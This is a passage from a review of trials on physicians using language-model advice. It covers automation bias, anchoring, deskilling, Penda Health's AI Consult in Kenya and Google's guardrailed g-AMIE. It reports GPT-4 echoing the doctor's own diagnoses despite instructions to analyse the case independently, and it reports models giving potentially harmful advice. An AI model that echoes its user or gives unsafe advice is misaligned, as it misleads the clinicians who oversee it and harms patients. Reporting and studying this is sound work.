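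Before they saw any advice, the doctors in the AI group also scored only 25.4%, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. They may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the 32-point improvement within the AI group.

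Skin doctors also did better with advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an agent called CORA that searches guidelines and a textbook, checks whether it has found enough, searches again if it hasn't, and then answers with links to its sources. For the trial it ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Each of 46 doctors from 21 countries answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and only one of the 46 did worse overall.

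The experiment had no group that reconsidered each question without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The researchers also used only the questions for which CORA had found enough material, less than half of the original set.

A Spanish experiment came closer to an ordinary consultation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In some of them, an assistant running on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctor's three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. The researchers chose hard cases and banned all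 other reference sources, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would in a clinic. One of the researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

Advice about treatment may matter most when doctors are outside their own field. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans and then revised them after reading an AI's recommendations. Their plans followed guidelines 50.5% of the time at first and 70.0% afterwards. On specialist cases, the figure doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. The doctors left their plan unchanged in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones, so they deferred most on the cases where they would have found it hardest to spot an error. Part of the improvement may be stylistic, since doctors write short notes and the first drafts lost marks mostly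 for omissions.

### Earlier trials with GPT-4

The first well-known trial of this kind found almost no benefit. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Goh, Gallo and colleagues suggested that doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations.

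The same group had more success with management, the decisions about tests and treatment that often have no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial published in final form in 2025, 92 physicians worked through five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those with only the usual sources. They also spent longer on each case and did no better than GPT-4 alone.

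Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, then asked whether the problem lay in how doctors and the model worked together. They reused the vignettes from the 2024 diagnosis trial and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of 70 US physicians, 27 could use the AI from the start and 43 gave their own answers first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%. The baseline of 75% came from the AI-second group's own first answers rather than from a separate group of doctors.

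| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | GPT-4, with special instructions | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | GPT-4, with special instructions | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
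| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout, with search | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The scores measure different things, so comparisons are most useful within a row. Everett and colleagues give two figures for the AI alone. The last figure for CORA is calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues published.

In the 2024 trial, doctors had a chatbot and had to decide what to ask it. The later trials gave them a complete answer, which may explain why advice helped more. But the comparison groups also differed, because the unassisted doctors in the kidney trial and the Spanish simulation had no reference sources, while those in both GPT-4 diagnosis trials could use them. Doctors in Everett's trial also had more practice with generative AI, since only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

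### When a doctor's review helps

Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The doctor corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share o of its right answers, and the final accuracy is:

joint accuracy = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)c

The first part counts the right answers that survive the review, and the second counts the errors that the doctor fixes. Review improves on the AI alone only if the doctor fixes more answers than he or she spoils:

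(1 − p)c > p × o, which is the same as p < c ÷ (c + o)

Suppose a doctor corrects 30% of an AI's errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the doctor's review raises accuracy to 75.5%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same review lowers accuracy to 88.5%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to get wrong. Among 1,000 patients, the more accurate AI makes 100 errors, of which the doctor corrects 30, and gives 900 right answers, of which the doctor changes 45 to wrong ones. This doctor's review lowers accuracy when the AI is right more than about 85.7% of the time.

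The skin trial provides real values for all three quantities. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so p was 0.875. Doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, which makes c 0.337. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 that CORA got right, which makes o 0.104. "Spoiling" is a slightly unfair word for most of these, because in 61 of the 67 the doctor had started with a wrong answer and failed to correct it. The formula then gives:

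0.875 × 0.896 + 0.125 × 0.337 = 0.826

Doctors were 12 points more accurate with CORA's advice than without it, but 5 points less accurate than CORA alone. With the same c and o, the doctors' review would have improved on CORA's accuracy only if CORA had been right less than about 76% of the time.

Reviews that pool many experiments have found that a person working with AI does not always do better than the AI alone. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and three colleagues, which cites an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Where people were better than the AI, working with it improved their performance, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance. The essay predicts that AI working alone could be ready for some clinical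 work by 2030. Two of Emanuel's colleagues have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, but it describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

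The formula gives all errors equal weight. In the example with 1,000 patients, the doctor corrects 30 wrong answers and changes 45 correct answers to wrong ones. If each corrected error would have done twice as much harm as each new one, the review prevents more harm than it causes, even though it lowers accuracy. Review by a doctor who reliably catches rare fatal doses may be worthwhile at almost any value of o.

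The formula can include facts that only the doctor has, but the trials can't measure their value because the doctor and the AI read the same vignette. In a clinic, a doctor may see that the man with atrial fibrillation has lost weight, or get him to mention his ibuprofen. That knowledge would raise c, and the messy record would lower p, so vignettes probably make review look less useful than it is. But a clinic is busier than an experiment, and a tired doctor may check less.

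The same doctor's c and o can vary, depending on how the software presents its advice, how hard the advice is to check and how often it has been wrong before. A doctor who has seen 200 correct drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully, which would lower c as the AI improves.

### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The most direct test of it in doctors using a language model took place in Pakistan in 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors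 into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, so the loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably about 28 points. Physicians were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether these physicians would have done better with no advice. An earlier simulation with 223 health professionals suggests that they might have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice in that simulation lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

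Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When that rating was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from about 82% to 46%.

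A doctor can agree with an assistant's wrong diagnosis without deferring to it, because the same misleading symptoms can lead both to the same error. The Spanish simulation separated deference from shared error by also running its assistant in the background of consultations where the doctor couldn't see it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who couldn't see it still gave a matching diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could. The advice therefore accounted for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even this difference could have been due to chance, since the study had few such cases.

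Citations can make bad advice more persuasive. When a doctor in the skin trial was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A source can discuss the right disease and the right drug without proving the answer. Doctors also accepted good advice more often when a source seemed to support it, 76.9% of the time compared with 34.0% without one. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources generously.

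The wording of AI advice may by itself change people's minds. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, gave US medical licensing questions to 162 people recruited online who said they had medical training. After reading an analysis from GPT-5.1, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one in 25.6% of trials and a right answer to a wrong one in 2.4%. Across all eight models tested, 58.9% of the explanations that the researchers classified described the AI as a reliable or expert source. One participant correctly reasoned that a patient with earwax and good hearing needed little attention, then switched because the AI mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss. Participants got fewer than half the questions right on their own, so practising doctors might be harder to sway.

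### Anchoring and rejected good advice

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or opinion one encounters. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" at the top of a draft may interpret the rest of the record as evidence for or against pneumonia and never consider a clot in the lung. In a study described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more.

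The model can also anchor on the doctor. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each of their groups and found that the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of the AI-first cases and 48% of the AI-second cases, in which doctors had pasted their own answers into the system. The model often followed the doctor despite being instructed to analyse the case independently. A doctor who asks for a second opinion this way may get their own opinion back, apparently supported by the AI. The same problem of shared errors limits teams of software agents.

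Doctors also reject good advice. Psychologists call a general distrust of machine advice "algorithm aversion." According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject have found it, most strongly among highly trained experts. In the kidney trial, doctors failed to correct 93 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 offered the right diagnosis. They may have distrusted the software, or judged each suggestion on its merits and found it implausible.

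In the skin trial, when doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to adopt its answer 35.7% of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their own answer 35.4% of the time. Despite the similar rates, doctors made the first mistake 61 times and the second only 17 times, because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of an accurate system could therefore do more harm than good, since it might help them catch more errors but would also lead them to reject more right answers. A useful remedy has to help doctors tell good advice from bad, instead of changing how much they trust all of it.

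### Whether doctors lose their own skill

A doctor's ability to correct an AI depends partly on being able to do the work without it. Doctors who rely on the AI may lose that ability, which is called deskilling, and their review of its output could then weaken over the years even if the software stayed the same. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

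Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that experienced doctors did without AI at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. The detection rate fell from 28.4% before the centres had the system to 22.4% afterwards, possibly because the doctors had come to depend on the system.

The study was observational. It compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it. Doctors who switch back and forth might perform worse on days without AI but recover once they stop using it altogether.

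Pedersen and colleagues tested how doctors perform after an AI system is removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that can stand in for the adenoma rate without requiring laboratory results.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
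| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. This is evidence against lasting deskilling, but it doesn't rule out a fair amount of it. For the experienced doctors, the statistical range includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. They also gained well over a year of practice during the study, so normal learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

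Other evidence is more reassuring but no stronger. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. A small retrospective Polish study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better than those who trained without it. All of this work concerns spotting things on a screen. None of these studies measured whether doctors who read finished diagnoses and treatment plans for years might lose a different skill, such as thinking of an unusual cause.

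### Remedies that researchers have tested

Committing to a view before seeing the AI's, the obvious defence against anchoring, did not help doctors when Everett and colleagues tested the order directly. Doctors who saw the AI's answer second scored 3 points lower overall than those who saw it first, which could be chance, and 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which probably was not. The test had a flaw because the model saw the doctor's answer before giving its own. The model also seldom gave bad advice, so an independent first view had little to protect against. A fairer test would have the AI finish its analysis before it sees the doctor's. Bentegeac and colleagues prepared GPT-5's suggestions in advance, and their doctors almost never gave up a right answer. The same doctors failed to use about half of the good advice that could have corrected them, which may be partly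 because they had committed first.

Showing uncertainty has better support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. Each rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points.

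The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it isn't clear which one helped. Deliberate errors may also be easier for other models to detect than natural ones. Models from different companies make many of the same errors, as Zhang and colleagues found with cancer decisions, so all three could approve the same mistake and show the doctor a green light.

Explanations seem less reliable than warnings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explaining an AI's advice doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. The citations in the skin trial fit that pattern. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should flag weak searches and indicate whether a source proves an answer or only discusses the same subject, but they haven't tested either idea.

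AI training for doctors is often recommended, but little direct evidence supports it. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians in Pakistan received AI training before the trial. The nephrology paper reports the result as 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without it, a much larger benefit than in the 2024 American trial. Because every participant was trained, the trial measured the effect of AI on trained doctors, not the effect of training. The 44 physicians in the wrong-advice trial had 20 hours of training, and the wrong advice still lowered scores by 14 points. To find out whether training helps doctors tell good advice from bad, a trial would have to give trained and untrained doctors the same mixture of both.

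Another approach is to divide the cases so that the doctor and the AI don't both work on every one. The formula shows why this might work. Take the AI that is right 90% of the time and the doctor who corrects 30% of its errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, the AI is confident in 800 and right in 96% of those, but is unsure about the other 200 and right in only 66% of them.

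| Who decides | Right answers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone | 900 |
| Doctor reviews every case | 885 |
| Doctor reviews only the 200 unsure cases | 914 |

The doctor now reviews only the cases where the AI is below the break-even point of 85.7%. This review takes a fifth of the time, and the doctor could use the time saved to examine the patients whose cases are in doubt.

Everett and colleagues cite an early example from 2020, in which Wilder and colleagues studied the detection of breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. They trained a model to do best on the slides that pathologists found hardest, and to decide when to pass a slide to a person. Dividing cases this way would be riskier for treatment plans than for image analysis with a known right answer, because it depends on the AI having low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. A wrong fact in the record, such as the anticoagulant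 patient's outdated weight, would not lower its confidence.

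## A checker in the background of Kenyan clinics: Penda Health's AI Consult

At Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, the clinician takes the history, makes the diagnosis and chooses the drugs. After each step, a language model tool called AI Consult comments on the clinician's work. Two large studies have tested the tool on real patients. In the first, clinicians who had it made fewer errors, judging by their notes. In the second, a randomised trial, their notes were again better, but treatment failed about as often for their patients as for those of clinicians without the tool.

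Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, do a year's internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. They see patients of every age with every kind of complaint, often with no senior colleague to ask.

### From a button to a background check

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but that clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. The tool could therefore miss errors by clinicians who were confident but wrong, because they had no reason to press the button.

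*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a panel of Kenyan doctors of 1,469 visits in which a clinician had used the button to ask for advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician made no changes in response. The panel found safety concerns in the clinician's original notes for 547 visits, and the advice led to a full or partial fix in only 118 of them (22%). The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of them (58%).

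The comparison may be unfair in suggesting that clinicians preferred bad advice to good. The researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing.

### A visit, step by step

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and gives examples from real visits. In one, a mother brought in a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The clinician typed in the child's vital signs and complaint, then the history and examination, the test results, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time a clinician leaves one of these fields, the records system sends everything entered so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's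 GPT-4o. The model's instructions describe the clinics and the relevant guidelines, and include examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then leave the entry as it is or change it, in which case the model checks it again.

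The child's stool test showed no parasites, but the clinician prescribed metronidazole, a drug for parasites and some bacteria, along with rehydration salts. AI Consult displayed a red alert that the results did not support using metronidazole, and the clinician removed the drug.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back in front of the patient was awkward.

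### Keeping clinicians from ignoring it

Conventional prescribing software tends to cause alert fatigue because it typically shows a warning whenever an order matches a rule, even if the clinician has already accounted for the risk. Rules can still work well within a narrow area. Penda's rule-based reminders, introduced in 2019–2020 alongside other quality work, helped raise guideline adherence from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered only some common conditions. A language model can comment on almost any condition, so it has far more chances to interrupt.

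Penda's main defence was to reserve pop-ups for red alerts and to adjust what counted as red. Early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. It was reasonable to request the missing details, but collecting them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs stayed red. In testing, acknowledging an alert could trigger a check on a half-written note and produce another alert, until engineers fixed the loop. Penda also needed the green tick, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

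Some false alarms remained. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

### The first study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The final groups had 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The physicians scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

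The main results cover March and April. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with it | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% |

The tool therefore prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The reduction in testing errors could be due to chance once the analysis allows for differences between clinicians. The raters were strict, counting an unnecessarily broad antibiotic as an error, but half of the treatment plans still failed their standard with the tool on.

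Patients treated with AI Consult did not clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients treated without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Visits with the tool also took longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

### Why the rollout mattered

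Penda tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning that the model's last check on at least one part of the visit was still red. The model also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts, so Penda could compare them with clinicians who could. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. By the end it had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool and was still about 40% among the rest.

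In between, observers in the clinics found that simultaneous requests had slowed the system down, and engineers sped it up. Some clinicians were writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the visit. Respected colleagues in each clinic promoted the tool, and managers sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their ranking among their peers.

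The effect on errors grew as well. In February, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 6.4% and treatment errors by 4.3%, though both reductions could be due to chance. In March and April, the reductions were 16.0% and 12.7%. Because the repairs, the coaching and the clinicians' growing experience overlapped, the study can't separate their effects. The coaching also didn't work for everyone, as the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

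During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit. During that visit, the model had produced several red alerts to recheck the child's breathing and give oxygen. The pop-ups were not yet appearing reliably, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

The ranking raises a question about who really decides. Clinicians could formally ignore any alert, but ignoring one counted against them. That is reasonable only if red alerts are usually right. Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour with the physicians' ratings:

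| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours were related to the error rates for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Even for treatment, raters found no error in about a third of the visits left in red, and found an error in about a third of those that ended in green. A clinician who took the green tick as approval would often have been wrong, and automation bias makes that mistake likely.

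### The randomised trial

The stronger evidence comes from a later trial in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Expert reviewers who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which events counted.

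Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. That range corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

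A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from any tool in clinics where nearly everyone recovers. They estimate that detecting a modest difference in rarer events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients. The reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 admissions and six deaths to AI Consult, but a trial of this size could also miss a rare harm.

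The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may be a better guide to what happens when a clinic simply switches it on. It began in the same company four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before. They may have kept habits they learned from it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, so they had not learned to ignore the alerts the way people learned to ignore those from older systems. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in just 28.4% of cases.

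### Better notes or better care

As in the first study, clinicians with AI Consult did better when their notes were reviewed. Across 2,000 visits, they had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, and similarly higher odds for their treatment plan. The effect on patients is less clear.

A clinician who listens to a child's chest but doesn't write it down looks careless to a rater, and an alert that gets the clinician to write it down improves the score without changing the care. Notes in the first study were longer with the tool, at about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 without it. Treatment ratings are less exposed to this problem because a prescription is an action as well as a record, but documentation can still affect them. An antibiotic got the lowest score if nothing in the documented findings justified it, so recording one more finding could change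 the rating from an error to a sound plan.

The trial found little change in the specific decisions it examined. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 42% of those in the AI group and 46% of the others received correct antibiotic treatment, including none when none was needed. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure were also similar. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed moderate improvements. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run, though the four cents exclude the cost of building and maintaining the system.

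Both studies have commercial ties. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the first, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and many of its researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Agweyu and colleagues disclose that two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda. They also disclose that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, but say it had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

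### What the clinician keeps, and what the model can't see

The clinician commits to an answer before seeing the model's, so there is no finished draft to anchor on. This protection applies to only one step at a time, since a comment on the history arrives before the diagnosis and may well influence it.

Clinicians also keep practising the whole job, which should make deskilling less likely than if they only approved drafts. In the first study, the share of visits in which the model's first check on any part was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that the model wouldn't flag.

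The model can sometimes point out that a fact is missing. It is instructed to give a red alert if a child has a cough and trouble breathing but nobody has recorded a breathing rate. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Nairobi clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which she heard through her stethoscope and says she would otherwise have missed. But the notes have to contain some hint of a problem. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the first study, and in three the model could not have helped, because the clinician had never entered the crucial detail or the patient had left before the visit was over.

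## Agents take the history and a doctor signs the plan: the g-AMIE study

At Penda, the clinician does the work and the software comments on it. Google has tested the reverse with g-AMIE, a multi-agent system that interviews the patient, writes the clinical note, proposes a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor then reviews all of it and either sends the message or asks to see the patient.

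In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) compared g-AMIE with human clinicians working under the same rules in 60 simulated consultations. g-AMIE found the right diagnosis more often than the clinicians. When the reviewing doctors edited its drafts, they made the diagnosis worse more often than better.

### Separating the interview from the review

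AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that holds diagnostic conversations by text. The law generally reserves diagnosis and treatment for licensed professionals, so a doctor has to take responsibility for whatever AMIE recommends. A doctor could follow each conversation as it happens. Vedadi and colleagues give the example of Mo, a chat agent from the health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, so Mo can only hold as many conversations as the doctors on duty can follow.

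g-AMIE uses asynchronous oversight, in which the doctor reviews the case after the interview has ended. A patient could describe her symptoms at midnight and a doctor could read the result the next morning. But no doctor is watching during the interview, so the agent has to keep back anything that needs a doctor's approval. The "g" stands for "guardrailed", after this restriction.

What g-AMIE must withhold is individualised medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as either of the following:

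- a specific diagnosis for this patient, based on an interpretation of their symptoms, medical history or test results
- a recommendation for managing this patient's condition, such as a treatment, drug, lifestyle change, test or referral tailored to their needs

The boundary between gathering information and giving advice is unclear in practice. In one consultation, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of their blood pressure readings would be helpful. This could be a request for information or a recommendation to monitor the condition, and the evaluator did not rate it as definite advice.

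### From first question to signed message

Three agents share the work, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The case of Amy Zhang, an invented 47-year-old patient in the study, illustrates each agent's role. An actor played her in a text chat, complaining of nausea, vomiting and burning stomach pain after meals.

The dialogue agent interviews the patient in three phases. It first takes a general history of symptoms, past illnesses, drugs, family and habits. Before each question, it updates a summary of the patient, which guides what it asks next. Once it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it starts asking questions that help distinguish between the possible conditions, and revises the list after each answer. In the last phase, it reads a summary back to the patient, asks for corrections, takes questions and explains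 that a doctor will review the conversation.

The most important fact in Zhang's case came out during the read-back. When the agent asked if it had missed anything, she said her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which suggests bleeding in the stomach or nearby.

The guardrail agent screens every reply before the patient sees it. If a reply contains individualised advice, the agent rewrites it, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait. The dialogue agent already has instructions to withhold advice, but patients often press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may provide one.

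Google's team tested the screening on 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations. Three medical students labelled each turn, and they agreed only 80% of the time. The team based its final labels on the two students who agreed most. Gemini matched those labels on about 96% of the turns, excluding the 11 used as examples in its instructions. The labels would have been slightly different with other students.

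Zhang asked whether it could be cancer, and the agent replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review her case. The guardrail worked as intended, but it also prevented the agent from sending a woman with possible internal bleeding to hospital, because a referral counts as individualised advice. The agent acknowledged that the coffee-ground vomit could be "a sign of something significant" and then told her to expect instructions by email. This restriction becomes more dangerous the longer a doctor takes to open such a case.

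After the interview, a third agent writes a note in the SOAP format, which most doctors learn in training. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan. The agent writes the subjective and objective parts from the transcript, entering "N/A" where the conversation provided nothing. It then uses the transcript and those two parts to write the assessment and plan. Finally, it writes the message to the patient in plain language.

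The agent can omit a fact the patient mentioned, even though it has the full transcript at every step. Zhang said she took ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers and make them bleed, and an ulcer was the leading diagnosis. The dialogue agent left the drug out of its read-back, and the plan listed spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol as things to avoid, but not ibuprofen. One of the human clinicians who interviewed the same character wrote in their plan that she should avoid such painkillers, although the actor hadn't mentioned taking any in that conversation.

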